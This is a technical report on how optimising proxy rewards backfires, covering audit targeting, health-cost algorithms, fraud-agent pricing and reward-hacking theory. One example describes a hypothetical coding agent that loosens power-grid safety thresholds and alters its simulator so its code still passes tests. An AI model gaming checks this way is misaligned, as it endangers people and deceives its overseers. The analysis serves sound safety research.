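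In their model, the state of the world has L attributes that a person values, and more of each is always better. Resources are limited, so increasing one attribute eventually means reducing another. The person gives an agent a proxy that increases with some of the attributes and ignores the rest. The agent then changes the world step by step until the proxy is as high as possible.

If this process settles, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest possible value. If one were still above its minimum, the agent could reduce it a little, use the freed resources to increase an attribute in the proxy, and score higher.

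This outcome isn't necessarily a disaster, since the lowest possible value may be tolerable. The main theorem gives the condition for disaster. For any level of well-being, however low, optimising any incomplete proxy will eventually push the person below it, provided that:

- the states that are both feasible and at least that good form a closed and bounded set, which loosely means that going far enough in any direction makes the world either impossible or worse than that level;
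- an omitted attribute can fall far enough.

The set must be closed and bounded for every level of well-being. Otherwise the guarantee fails, and an agent can maximise some incomplete proxies while the person keeps returning to a tolerable state. Diminishing returns are enough to meet this condition if total well-being and total resource use are each a sum of separate terms, one per attribute, and every attribute uses at least some minimum amount of resources per unit. Diminishing returns here means that the well-being gained per unit of resources never rises as an attribute grows, and that it approaches zero.

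The paper illustrates the problem with a system that recommends posts on a website. The designer values advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Overall value is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares can't exceed 100. An even split of 5 each gives a total of 20. An agent that maximises only revenue and engagement would end with about 7.1 of each and none of the other two, for a total of 14.1 (calculated here, assuming that no attribute can fall below zero). In the paper's simulation, overall value rises at first, then falls below where it started, whichever two attributes the agent's proxy contains.

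For a payment system, the attributes might be fraud stopped, honest sales completed, customers' goodwill and access to payment for people with no alternative. A dollar-weighted score includes only the first two. It would partly protect goodwill, since fewer wrongly blocked dollars usually means fewer angry customers. But goodwill would suffer when blocking fewer dollars angered more customers, for example if the agent could avoid blocking one honest $4,000 payment by blocking ninety honest $40 payments, which total $3,600.

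The worst possible loss here is large but finite, unlike the unlimited losses in the theorem, because an agent that can only block or pass payments can do no worse than get every decision wrong. The theorem gives a reason to expect neglected values to decline under heavy optimisation, but an owner can't use it to estimate how much harm a particular omission will do.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also analyse two remedies. The first is to have the agent keep every omitted attribute constant, so that any increase in a suitable proxy is a real improvement. They admit this is hard when the omitted attributes are numerous and unknown. The second is to keep revising the proxy so that it always contains the attributes that currently matter most per unit of resources. This guarantees improvement for a while after each revision, if the agent wastes no resources and changes the world slowly enough for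 people to react. If the agent might waste resources, the only safe choice is to switch it off at once. In theory, combining the two remedies leads to the best possible state.

### Tax audits ranked by probability and by dollars

The choice of what to count had large measurable effects in a study of tax audits. The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) audits less than 1% of individual returns in a typical recent year, so it has to choose which ones to examine. Black, Elzayn and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithmic Fairness and Vertical Equity*, used the agency's data to compare ways of ranking returns for audit.

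The data came from about 71,900 IRS audits of randomly chosen returns from 2010 to 2014. Random selection avoids the problem of selective labels, in which the truth is known only for returns that already looked suspicious enough to audit. In the random audits, the share of people who understated their tax by more than $200 rose with income, and the average understatement was highest in the top tenth. Yet in 2014 the IRS audited the lowest earners at a higher rate than any other group except people earning nearly $1 million.

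The researchers trained several models on three quarters of the data and tested them on the rest, scaling the results up to the whole country. Each model ranked the returns and selected the top 0.644%, or about 1.125 million audits a year. Some models ranked returns by the probability of an understatement above $200, and others by the expected dollars understated. A fruitless audit is one that finds no understatement above $200.

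| Model | Ranks returns by | Fruitless audits | Revenue | Cost to the IRS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear discriminant analysis | probability | 12.8% | $6.07 billion | $0.21 billion |
| Random forest | probability | 3.5% | $3.05 billion | $0.08 billion |
| Gradient boosting | probability | 4.2% | $4.05 billion | $0.08 billion |
| Random forest | expected dollars | 23.3% | $10.22 billion | $0.50 billion |
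| Gradient boosting | expected dollars | 20.0% | $10.20 billion | $0.50 billion |
| Perfect knowledge | actual dollars | 0% | $29.40 billion | $0.33 billion |

Linear discriminant analysis is a simple statistical method, similar to what the IRS has used historically. Random forests and gradient boosting combine many decision trees and can learn more complicated patterns. The random forest did much better than the simple method on the measure the classifiers were trained to improve, with barely a quarter as many fruitless audits, but it raised only half as much money. This is a plain example of Goodhart's law, since the method that better optimised the proxy did worse on revenue, one of the agency's main goals.

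When a model predicts only whether a mistake exists, a $300 mistake and a $30,000 one count equally. The random forest therefore selected lower-middle and middle earners with near-certain small mistakes, and nobody in the top fifth by income. Black and colleagues suggest that misreports by high earners are harder to predict, so their returns seldom reach the top of a list ordered by certainty.

Ranking by expected dollars moved the audits towards high earners and more than tripled the random forest's revenue. The average audit brought in about $9,100 instead of $2,700. But the number of fruitless audits rose from roughly 39,000 to 262,000 (both calculated from the paper's percentages), or one more for about every $32,000 of extra revenue. Whether the revenue justifies the extra fruitless audits depends on how much time and money innocent taxpayers lose to an audit and how much it worries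 them, which the study did not measure.

The researchers also kept the probability ranking but raised the amount that counts as a misreport. With a threshold of $5,000, the random forest concentrated even more on low earners. At $10,000, it shifted to high earners and raised $10.1 billion, but 64.1% of its audits counted as fruitless. That percentage may include audits that found several thousand dollars, because the paper's formula defines a fruitless audit by the threshold in use.

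### Constraints on who faces an audit

A different approach keeps the probability ranking and adds a fairness rule. Black and colleagues tested three standard fairness rules on the random forest, dividing taxpayers into ten equal-sized groups by income.

| Rule | Meaning | Revenue | Fruitless audits |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | $3.05 billion | 3.5% |
| Demographic parity | equal audit rates in every income group | $2.75 billion | 8.0% |
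| Equal true-positive rates | equal audit rates among people who misreport | $0.69 billion | 12.4% |
| Equalized odds | the same, and also equal rates among people who don't | $0.53 billion | 13.6% |

The paper's text rounds the lowest revenue to $600 million. The constraints reduced revenue without achieving the intended fairness. Training enforced each rule across all of the model's predictions, where it held to within about two percentage points, but the rules failed in the top 0.644% of predictions, the only ones selected for audit. The constrained models were trained on smaller samples, but this doesn't explain the lost revenue, because an unconstrained forest trained on a sample of the same size still raised $3.19 billion.

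Adjusting the finished model's cut-off for each income group worked no better. Two of the three rules left the overall pattern of audits unchanged, since these adjustments hardly affect the cases a model is most sure about. The third, equalized odds, shifted more audits to low earners.

The researchers then required that no income group face a lower audit rate than the group below it. This monotonicity constraint cost only $50 million and raised fruitless audits to 4.0%, but it also had only a modest effect. The resulting audits were still as concentrated on the fourth group as the rule allowed, with every higher group audited at the same rate as the fourth. Changing what the model predicted did far more for both revenue and the match between audits and actual understatements.

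### Ranking by return on audit cost

So far the budget has been a number of audits, but the IRS has a limited amount of money, and its audits vary widely in cost. It checks many tax credit claims by letter, while high earners' returns often need an experienced examiner in person. Audits in the top income group cost up to 41 times as much as the cheapest.

Black and colleagues set a budget of $125 million for each model, their estimate of what the agency spent on examiners' time in an average year. A fixed budget raises the most revenue when it is spent on the returns with the highest expected revenue per dollar of audit cost. When they selected returns this way, almost all the audits fell on low earners, whichever model made the predictions.

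The result looks excellent as an investment, since the random forest that predicted dollars brought in $21.1 billion, about twice as much as before, for a quarter of the cost. Cheap audits are attractive partly because the IRS treats an unanswered letter as an admission. The calculation leaves out what the audits cost the people audited. The agency often freezes a refund during an audit, and a low earner may need that refund for rent.

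With the same $125 million, choosing returns by expected dollars alone raised only $2.2 billion, because expensive audits soon used up the money, while choosing them by probability raised $3.7 billion. Choosing by expected dollars therefore did better only with a bigger budget, and an agency that adopts a better proxy without funding the extra work it requires may raise less money.

A tax agency could defensibly maximise the number of successful audits, dollars, or dollars per unit of cost, but each choice burdens different people. Maximising the number of successful audits burdens lower-middle and middle earners who make small, predictable mistakes. Maximising dollars burdens high earners, including many who owe no additional tax. Maximising dollars per unit of cost burdens low earners, because the agency has made them cheap to audit.

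These results come from the study's own models because the IRS keeps its selection methods secret. Even intensive random audits miss some tax evasion by high earners, so the true figures for this group may be higher. The study also leaves out deterrence, which might justify some attention to small mistakes.

### Which dollars to count

In a later study of IRS data, *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits*, Elzayn, Smith and colleagues (2024) found that a measure based on dollars still requires a choice of which dollars to count. They examined about 148 million returns and 780,000 audits, mainly for 2014. The IRS doesn't record race, so they estimated it from names and neighbourhoods and calculated upper and lower bounds for the disparity. Black taxpayers were audited at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of others.

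Much of this gap arose among people claiming the Earned Income Tax Credit (EITC), a payment to lower-income workers. EITC claimants are audited more often than most taxpayers, but that explains only part of the gap. Among EITC claimants alone, Black taxpayers were 2.9 to 4.4 times as likely to be audited.

The researchers used random audits to simulate two ways of choosing EITC claimants to audit, keeping the total number of audits the same. One ranked returns by the dollars of tax credits probably claimed in error. The other ranked them by all the tax probably underreported, from any source.

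| How returns are chosen | Audit rate, Black claimants | Audit rate, other claimants | Average underreporting per audited return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual IRS audits, 2014 | 3.00% | 1.04% | |
| Predicted credit errors | 2.84% | 1.09% | $5,952 |
| Predicted total underreporting | 0.45% | 1.71% | $10,164 |

Both simulated rankings use dollar amounts and not race. Switching from the ranking by credit errors to the other reverses the disparity and raises the average amount found by 71%. Public documents describe the main IRS program for EITC audits as a search for people who don't qualify for credits, and the simulated ranking by credit errors closely reproduces the agency's actual pattern. Elzayn and colleagues conclude that the focus on credit errors is an important cause of the disparity.

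The two objectives direct audits to different mistakes. Credit errors often involve a child whom the taxpayer wasn't entitled to claim, and audits found such errors on an estimated 27% of Black claimants' returns and 16% of others'. The rules contribute to this, since an unmarried partner often can't claim a child they helped support. The largest sums of unpaid tax, by contrast, come from people, disproportionately not Black, who have substantial business income but report so little of it that they appear to qualify for the credit.

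Audit costs also matter. Auditing an EITC return with substantial business income costs $369.70 on average, compared with $23.09 for other EITC returns. Ranking returns by total underreporting would raise the business share of these audits from 3% to 93%. The average audit would then cost about $345 instead of $34, but it would find about $4,200 more. The credit audits find more per dollar of audit cost, roughly $178 against $29 (calculated from the paper's averages). An agency can therefore defend either policy as efficient, depending on whether it uses the difference between the amount found and the audit cost or the ratio of the two.

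The objective explains only part of the racial disparity in audit rates. If the IRS knew exactly who had overclaimed credits and audited the largest cases, it would audit 2.31% of Black claimants and 1.23% of others, a smaller gap than when it chooses audits using predictions. Uneven prediction errors appear to add to the disparity. For example, the IRS checks claims against birth certificates, which more often lack the father's details for children on Black taxpayers' returns.

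### Health spending as a measure of need

Money can also fail as a proxy when a system predicts it accurately. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a commercial product that American health systems used to find patients who needed extra care. The product predicted each patient's medical costs for the coming year. By industry estimates, tools of this kind cover about 200 million people a year. At the hospital in the study, patients in the top 3% of predicted costs automatically qualified for a program with dedicated nurses and extra appointments.

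The researchers compared 6,079 Black patients with 43,539 White patients. The scores were fair to both groups as predictions of cost. Among patients with scores in the top 5%, Black patients went on to cost $35,541 on average and White patients $34,059. But at the score needed for automatic entry, Black patients had 4.8 chronic illnesses on average, compared with 3.8 for White patients.

The gap arose because the health system spent $1,801 less a year on Black patients than on White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. Possible reasons include difficulty getting to appointments, distrust of doctors and discrimination. A model that predicted spending perfectly would reproduce this gap, so testing its accuracy on spending could not reveal the problem. A simulation replaced healthier White patients above the entry score with sicker Black patients below it until the two groups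 were equally ill at the margin. This raised the Black share of those who qualified from 17.7% to 46.5%.

They then trained three new models on the same records, changing only what each one predicted.

| The model predicts | Share of all costs in its top 3% | Share of active chronic illnesses in its top 3% | Black share of its top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
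| Active chronic illnesses | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

All three targets sound like reasonable measures of who would benefit from extra care. The models trained on them perform fairly similarly on each other's targets but differ much more in whom they select. Even the middle option, which still counts spending but only the part that better care might prevent, raises the Black share of those selected by half.

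Doctors could overrule the scores, but they corrected little of the racial disparity. The patients who joined the program were 19.2% Black, compared with the 18.3% expected if the hospital had chosen at random among patients with similar scores. Choosing the patients with the most predicted illnesses within each score band would have given 26.9%.

The manufacturer repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million insured patients and confirmed the result. At equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients. The manufacturer then worked with the researchers to try predicting a combination of health and cost, using the same data and training method. The excess fell by 84%, to 7,758.

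## Estimating how much a wrong weight can cost

Many of the prices in these rewards are guesses, but an owner can still calculate what a wrong guess would cost. The calculation requires the fraudulent share of the money, a plausible range for the cost ratio and the agent's ROC curve.

### From four weights to one price

A point on the ROC plane gives a classifier's true-positive rate (TPR) and false-positive rate (FPR). Measured in dollars, TPR is dollar recall, and FPR is the share of honest money the agent blocks. Both rates are 0 for an agent that passes everything and 1 for one that blocks everything.

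Let q be the base rate, here the fraudulent share of all the money. For every dollar that arrives, the agent blocks q·TPR dollars of fraud and (1 − q)·FPR dollars of honest payments. Putting these amounts into the general reward gives, per dollar:

R = (a + c)·q·TPR − (b + d)·(1 − q)·FPR + d·(1 − q) − c·q

The last two terms are the reward for passing everything, which doesn't depend on the agent. Subtracting them and dividing by (a + c)·q leaves

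gain = TPR − s·FPR, where s = k·(1 − q)/q

and k is the cost ratio. A gain of 0.3 is worth as much as stopping 30% of the fraud without blocking a single honest payment. Passing everything has a gain of 0, and blocking everything has a gain of 1 − s.

The four weights therefore reduce to one number, s, and the gain is linear in the two rates. Classifiers with equal gain lie on a line of slope s, which *Robust Classification for Imprecise Environments* calls an iso-performance line. Lines closer to the top left have a higher gain.

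Two weightings rank every pair of classifiers the same way only if they have the same s. Suppose an agent starts blocking 2 percentage points more of the fraud and 1 point more of the honest money. The gain falls by about 0.03 if s = 4.95 and rises by about 0.015 if s = 0.495. These two values also move the gain in opposite directions whenever the change in fraud blocked is between 0.495 and 4.95 times the change in honest money blocked, with both measured in percentage points.

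On a fixed set of payments, equal s means equal k, but s also changes with the fraud rate. Frauds were about eight times rarer in eBay's Test S than in its training data, so with unchanged weights s is about eight times as high there (counting payments, not dollars). An agent that kept blocking the share of honest payments that was best in training would in effect be giving false positives about an eighth of the weight they should have.

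The reduction to a single price works only if all four entries are proportional to the payment amount. A flat fee like Elkan's $20 makes the total depend on the number of payments as well as their value, so two rates are no longer enough.

### An underpriced false positive

As an agent's cut-off moves, its two rates trace the ROC curve. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) gives Neyman and Pearson's proof that no classifier can beat the curve produced by ranking cases by their likelihood ratio. For payments, this ratio is the probability of the observed details if the payment is fraudulent, divided by their probability if it is honest.

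An agent that maximises its reward ends up at the point where the highest iso-performance line just touches the curve, so the curve's slope there equals the price in the reward. *The VOROS* (2024) gives a formal version that also covers curves with corners and straight segments.

A simple family of curves, chosen here for illustration, is TPR = FPR^r, with r between 0 and 1. Smaller values of r mean a better classifier, and r = 1 is guesswork. The slope is r·FPR^(r−1). If the right price is s but the reward uses s', the agent settles at

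FPR = (r/s')^(1/(1−r))

and its true gain there is

FPR·(s'/r − s)

This reaches zero when s' falls to r·s. With r = 0.5, underpricing false positives by a factor of two eliminates the benefit of having an agent, while with r = 0.2 it takes a factor of five. Both results assume that s is above 1, so that blocking everything would be worse than passing everything. The weaker the classifier, the more accurate the owner's prices need to be.

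Suppose 1% of the money is fraudulent, and blocking a legitimate dollar costs 5% of what blocking a fraudulent dollar gains. Then q = 0.01, k = 0.05 and s = 4.95. The table uses r = 0.2. The last column shows each agent's score if false positives are counted at a tenth of their true cost.

| Price in the reward | Honest money blocked | Fraud blocked | True gain | Score at a tenth of the right price |
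|---|---|---|---|---|
| ten times too high | 0.1% | 25% | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| twice too high | 0.8% | 38% | 0.34 | 0.37 |
| right | 1.8% | 45% | 0.36 | 0.44 |
| half | 4.3% | 53% | 0.32 | 0.51 |
| a fifth | 13.5% | 67% | 0.00 | 0.60 |
| a tenth | 32.2% | 80% | −0.80 | 0.64 |

Out of $1 million in payments, $10,000 of which is fraud, an agent with the correct weight on blocked honest payments stops about $4,500 of the fraud and blocks $18,000 of honest payments. With a tenth of that weight, the agent stops another $3,500 of fraud but blocks $319,000 of honest payments.

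Underweighting false positives is more harmful than overweighting them, because it can leave the owner worse off than having no agent. An agent that overweights them misses fraud it should have stopped, but its gain stays positive however large the error. With r = 0.5 the owner has less to lose, because even the correct weight yields a gain of only 0.05.

A tenfold error is plausible. The few-shot reward that a language model wrote for eBay has a cost ratio of about 0.0052 at the first checkpoint, roughly a tenth of the 0.05 assumed here. Qu and colleagues avoided the consequences by choosing the cut-offs separately.

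### Prices known only within a range

*A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (2025) recommends asking experts for plausible bounds on the cost ratio and warns against using the base rate in place of that ratio, since rare outcomes are often the costly ones. Inverse-frequency weights always set s to 1. In the example, that is about a fifth of the right price, and the true gain would be less than 0.01.

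*Instance-Level Costs for Nuanced Classifier Evaluation* (2026) argues that even approximate costs are better than treating all mistakes as equal. This is true when the errors in the costs are moderate. Training with equal costs (k = 1, as in $TP minus $FP) gives a true gain of 0.21, while a cost estimate that is off by a factor of two in either direction gives at least 0.32. But an estimate that is ten times too low gives −0.80, which is much worse than using equal costs.

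Suppose the experts can say only that k lies between 0.025 and 0.1. The next table shows the true gain for each combination of the owner's chosen ratio and the correct ratio, again with r = 0.2.

| | Owner picks 0.025 | Owner picks 0.05 | Owner picks 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| True ratio 0.025 | 0.43 | 0.40 | 0.36 |
| True ratio 0.05 | 0.32 | 0.36 | 0.34 |
| True ratio 0.1 | 0.11 | 0.27 | 0.30 |

The middle value always gives a result within about 0.03 of the best for the true ratio. An owner who cares most about the worst case would pick 0.1, which guarantees at least 0.30. Only the lowest value risks a large loss, so further research into the price matters most for an owner who is considering a low one.

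Real curves often have corners, because a system may offer only a few workable settings. *Multiobjective Optimization of Classifiers* (2014) points out that if every price in the plausible range leads to the same corner, the choice doesn't depend on which price is right. For example, an agent might have two settings besides passing or blocking everything. The cautious one blocks 2% of honest money and 45% of fraud, and the aggressive one blocks 30% and 80%. Any price between 1.25 and 22.5 selects the cautious setting. If the right price is 4.95, an owner could underprice false positives almost fourfold without reducing the true gain. Just below 1.25, the reward favors the aggressive setting, and the true gain drops from 0.35 to −0.69.

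### A score that rises while the goal falls

The rows of the first table also show a path that training could take. Suppose an agent starts by passing everything, and its reward uses a tenth of the right price. As it learns to block more, it moves along the curve through each row in order, and its score rises at every step, from 0.25 to 0.64. As Goodhart's law predicts, the true gain rises only until the agent blocks 1.8% of honest money, and then it falls, turning negative at 13.5%.

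Most of the loss in true gain comes from the last small improvements in the proxy score. Between the final two rows, the proxy score improves by 0.03 while the true gain falls by 0.80. The proxy score is nearly flat around its maximum, but the true gain peaks elsewhere and is still falling steeply there.

A wrong weight needn't make the true gain fall during training. An agent that starts by blocking half of all payments at random has a true gain of −1.98. Training on the same reward would bring it to −0.80, and the true gain could rise throughout. An owner who looked only for a fall would find nothing wrong, even though the trained agent would do worse than a policy of passing every payment. Comparing the two would reveal the problem.

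### Why two rewards almost always disagree

The ROC result is a special case of a more general theorem. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call a proxy and a true reward hackable if some change of policy raises the proxy reward and lowers the true one, and unhackable otherwise.

When the agent may use any stochastic policy, meaning any policy that can choose partly at random, the theorem allows only two kinds of unhackable pair, both uninteresting. Either the rewards are equivalent, meaning that they rank all policies in the same order, or one of them is trivial, meaning that it gives every policy the same value. A simplified reward is therefore never perfectly safe in this setting.

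The proof is short for policies that can toss a coin once at the start and then stick to the result:

1. Suppose two non-trivial rewards are unhackable. Then one policy is best under both, and another is worst under both.
2. Mix the two by following the best with probability λ and the worst otherwise. As λ goes from 0 to 1, both rewards rise steadily from their minimum to their maximum.
3. Take any other policy. Some value of λ gives a mixture that equals it on the first reward, and some value gives a mixture that equals it on the second.
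4. If these values differ, a mixture halfway between them beats the policy on one reward and loses to it on the other, so the rewards are hackable after all.
5. The values must therefore match for every policy, which means that both rewards rank all policies in the same order.

The proof is longer for policies that make a fresh random choice in every situation. It uses the fact that expected reward is a weighted sum of the policy's visit counts, which are the numbers of times it takes each action in each situation (with later visits usually counting for less). The result requires only that the set of policies has some volume, meaning that a policy can vary a little in every direction. The result still holds if we consider only policies that score close to the maximum, or only policies that are almost deterministic, because both sets have volume.

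### Choosing from a short list

A finite list of policies has no volume, and safe simplifications can exist. Skalse and colleagues give the example of a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, where its owner values each clean room equally. A reward for cleaning the attic and the bedroom is safe because it never ranks a less valuable set of clean rooms above a more valuable one. A reward for cleaning only the attic is unsafe because it ranks a clean attic above a clean bedroom and kitchen together. Roughly speaking, leaving out details is harmless if together they matter less than any single detail that stays in.

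Their theorem for finite lists stated that every true reward has some proxy that is safe without being trivial or equivalent, provided that at least two policies on the list have different visit counts. This condition was slightly too weak, though the difference rarely matters in practice. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects it by requiring that the visit counts not all lie on one straight line. If they did all lie on one line, every reward would rise along it, fall along it or stay constant, so a proxy could only reproduce the true ranking, reverse it or be trivial.

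A payment example shows how the finite result works and how fragile it is. In the earlier case, the true gain is 0 for passing everything, −3.95 for blocking everything and 0.36 for the correctly priced agent. Peirce's score, TPR minus FPR, is 0, 0 and 0.43 for the same policies. It ties the two trivial policies but puts no pair in the wrong order, so it is a safe way to choose among these three. If the agent trained at half the right price is added, it ranks first with a score of 0.49, although its true gain is only 0.32.

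### Possible disagreements and likely ones

Hackability describes a worst case, which may never arise. The half-price reward is hackable. An agent that blocks 20% of honest money and 72% of fraud scores 0.23 under it, more than an agent that passes everything, but has a true gain of −0.27. However, an agent that fully maximises the half-price reward ends up elsewhere on the curve and keeps 89% of the achievable gain.

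Skalse and colleagues accept much of this, saying that their definition is arguably too strict and that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking". The definition also counts policies with a low proxy score and a high true value, which training is unlikely to find. Their example is a dishwashing agent that happens to solve climate change.

They reply that nobody can yet predict which policies a training run will pass through. Reinforcement learning often ends at a policy that is not the best one under its reward, and further training can then change its behaviour suddenly. The next run may therefore end at a policy that seems out of reach today. An unhackable proxy would protect the owner whichever policies training passed through, but the theorem rules out unhackability for nearly every proxy.

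A graded measure is more useful for setting prices. Skalse and colleagues suggest ignoring disagreements below some tolerance, and *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* develops the idea for agents that plan with an inaccurate model of their surroundings. In the payment example, the half-price and tenth-price rewards are both hackable, but only the tenth-price reward is a serious problem. The half-price agent's true gain is 0.04 lower than the correctly priced agent's, while the tenth-price agent's is 1.16 lower.

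### The angle between two rewards

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) measures the distance between two rewards as an angle. It treats each reward as an arrow with one coordinate for every combination of situation and action, and keeps only the directions in which policies can differ. An angle of 0° means the two rewards rank all policies identically, and 180° means they rank them in reverse order.

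They tested how often optimising a proxy backfires in small artificial worlds, such as grids, trees and networks of random transitions. For each world, they drew two random rewards, treated one as the true reward and blended it with the other to make ten proxies at increasing distances from the true reward. They then optimised each proxy with increasing pressure. In 19.3% of the experiments, the true reward ended below an earlier peak. That figure depends on how they generated the worlds and proxies, so it doesn't estimate how often a fraud system would go wrong. By their measure, the payment agent that improved from −1.98 to −0.80 would not count as a failure.

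Their explanation is geometric. The visit counts that an agent can achieve form a solid with flat sides, and each reward has a fixed direction in it. An optimiser starting inside the solid moves in the proxy's direction, which also raises the true reward if the angle between the two rewards is below 90°. Each time the path hits a new side, it turns and follows the surface in a direction that still raises the proxy but may lower the true reward. The proxy rises more slowly per unit of distance as the path goes on, which makes later turns more likely to lower the true reward.

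In the ROC plane, two rewards with positive prices are always less than 90° apart, because both increase when the agent catches more fraud and blocks less money from honest transactions. An agent that starts out blocking at random will therefore improve at first under almost any price, so its early progress is weak evidence that the price is right. The paper also describes a counterpart to the agent with two settings, a world with two states and two actions in which the best policy jumps to a different corner once the angle passes a critical size.

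### When to stop training

Karwowski and colleagues use this geometry to decide when to stop training. The owner sets an upper limit θ on the angle between the proxy and the true reward. At each step, the program divides the increase in proxy reward by the distance the policy has moved in visit counts. Training stops when this ratio falls below sin(θ) times the length of the proxy's arrow. Until then, no reward within angle θ of the proxy is falling, so the true reward can't be falling either.

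The rule prevented a drop in every experiment, but on average it lost between 10% and 44% of the reward, depending on the type and size of the world. This is because it stops as soon as any possible true reward would begin to fall, even though most of the others would keep rising. The losses were smaller when the proxy was close to the true reward. If the owner sets θ too low, the guarantee no longer holds, and the result can be as bad as training without a limit.

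For an agent moving up a ROC curve, the equivalent rule is to stop when the slope has fallen to the highest plausible price of a false positive. Training with that price from the start leads to the same point, so an owner who doubts only this price can raise it instead. Early stopping is more useful when the owner suspects that the reward is wrong but can't say which part. It requires estimating the angle, for instance by having experts judge a sample of policies.

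### Errors with heavy tails

Goodhart's law can also operate without training, when someone picks the best-scoring candidate from a large pool. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) models the proxy as the goal plus an error and studies the effect of stricter selection. The outcome depends on the tails of the goal and error distributions, meaning how quickly the probability of an extreme value shrinks. A heavy tail, such as a power law, makes enormous values much more common than a normal distribution does.

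If a candidate's score is extremely high, either the candidate is superb or the error in the score is huge. The more likely explanation is whichever has the heavier-tailed distribution, quality or error. If it is error, strict selection mostly picks candidates whose scores contain large errors.

Selecting by score can even favour bad candidates. A poor candidate needs a bigger error to pass a given threshold than a good one. When errors follow a power law, the average overshoot grows with the size of the error needed, so the poor candidates that pass tend to have the highest scores.

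*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) drops the assumption that the error is independent of the goal. The table combines the main cases from both papers.

| Goal | Error | Effect of ever stricter selection |
|---|---|---|
| normal | normal, with smaller variance | the goal keeps improving, though the proxy becomes less informative near the top |
| between 0 and 1 | power law, independent | the goal improves, then falls back to the average of an unselected candidate |
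| power law | power law with a lighter tail, independent | the proxy becomes almost perfect |
| power law | power law with a heavier tail, independent | the proxy becomes negatively correlated with the goal |
| exponential | power law, largest when the goal is low | the goal falls to its minimum |

When the goal and the error are both normally distributed, how much of the measured improvement is real depends on their variances. If the error is independent of the goal and has a quarter of the goal's variance, four fifths of a very high score is real. This is the mild, regressional form of Goodhart's law that Manheim and Garrabrant describe.

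The power-law cases can be much worse. For a bounded goal, El-Mhamdi and Hoang calculate that even a correlation of 0.99 between proxy and goal may not justify selecting fewer than the top 14% of candidates. Safely selecting the top 1% would require a correlation of about 0.99995. But in one of their examples, where both goal and error follow power laws, the correlation turned negative only when selecting about one candidate in four million.

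El-Mhamdi and Hoang also simulate a recommender system whose designers underestimate how addictive its content is. Across 100,000 candidate algorithms, the measured and true scores have a correlation of 0.8. The algorithm with the highest measured score, 61,099, has a true score of only 986, while the best true score among the candidates is 56,539. This toy model illustrates how little an overall correlation may reveal about the top candidate, though they don't offer it as proof that the same thing happens in practice.

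Harm can be unlimited in theory. In one constructed case, the error averages zero and has the same small variance at every level of the goal, but its tail is heaviest for the worst candidates. The expected goal then falls without bound as selection tightens.

The theorems that predict harm apply only when the error has a heavy tail, and a few very large payments don't guarantee that. If the owner's goal is itself in dollars, a huge payment affects the goal as well as the proxy, so the risk depends on whether the goal or the error has the heavier tail. The error is more likely to have it if the goal is to protect as many cardholders as possible while the reward counts dollars. A short test period might have a similar effect, because an agent could score high just by happening to catch one enormous fraud.

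How candidates are scored also matters. eBay's 2025 search compared roughly 600 agents by dollar precision, which always lies between 0 and 1, whereas a total in dollars has no fixed upper limit. The error in a bounded score can't have a heavy tail, so these theorems give no reason to expect a reversal when agents are compared by dollar precision.

Neither paper covers the case where the goal is heavy-tailed and the error depends on the goal. A mispriced dollar reward could easily be such a case, because its error grows with the honest dollars blocked.

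Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, argue that nobody can locate the breaking point in advance, because that would require a formula for the true goal. They propose limiting the optimisation of general-purpose AI, while acknowledging that the heavy-tail results hold only for particular families of distributions. Their argument is weaker for a payment agent with a wrong price, because the owner can measure the ROC curve on labeled payments and calculate where the gain disappears for each plausible price. It is stronger for values missing from the reward, where Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem predicts harm but not its size.

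### More capable agents

In all these examples, the agent can only block or pass payments. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) consider agents with a vast range of possible actions and a fixed reward that depends only on outcomes. They prove that, under certain conditions, such an agent will cause a catastrophe if it is sufficiently capable, unless its designer supplies an enormous amount of information about what people value.

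One of their examples is a coding agent that maintains the software of a power grid. It is rewarded for keeping outages low and passing periodic simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds that trigger them, then alters the simulator so that its code still passes. The agent is dangerous because it is competent; an untrained agent taking random actions would do little harm, because it could hardly get a code change accepted.

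The theorem sets a minimum for the information in the reward, measured in bits. The minimum is the product of two factors:

- The first factor grows as safe outcomes become rarer among those that an arbitrary objective would lead to.
- The second is 1 divided by the probability that a capable agent could bring about a particular outcome if it tried. It arises because the designer can't know in advance which safe outcomes will be achievable, so the reward has to identify many alternatives.

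Suppose, using inputs invented for this report, that values run from 0 to 1, anything below 0.5 counts as a catastrophe, and optimising an arbitrary objective yields about 0.01. The first factor is then about 2.3 bits. If the chance of achieving any chosen outcome is one in a million, the reward must contain at least 2.3 million bits, or roughly 290 kilobytes. A company could easily supply that much. Marklund and colleagues expect the requirement to be far larger, because describing a single safe outcome for the coding agent might take terabytes, and the designer might need to describe millions or billions.

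The strongest assumption is that knowing the value of one outcome reveals nothing about the value of any other. People do generalise, since someone who dislikes one blackout will dislike the next. In the paper's second version of the theorem, each group of similar outcomes shares a value, but one group's value still reveals nothing about another's. The theorem also assumes that the agent knows its environment and maximises the proxy exactly. It remains open how far the conclusion extends to agents that generalise well about human preferences.

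The same paper has a more encouraging result, called Goldilocks' law. Given any information at all, some proxy, optimised to some limited degree, does better than the best policy chosen without information. A penalty for departing from that uninformed policy limits the optimisation. The result requires that some of the best uninformed policies turn out better than others.

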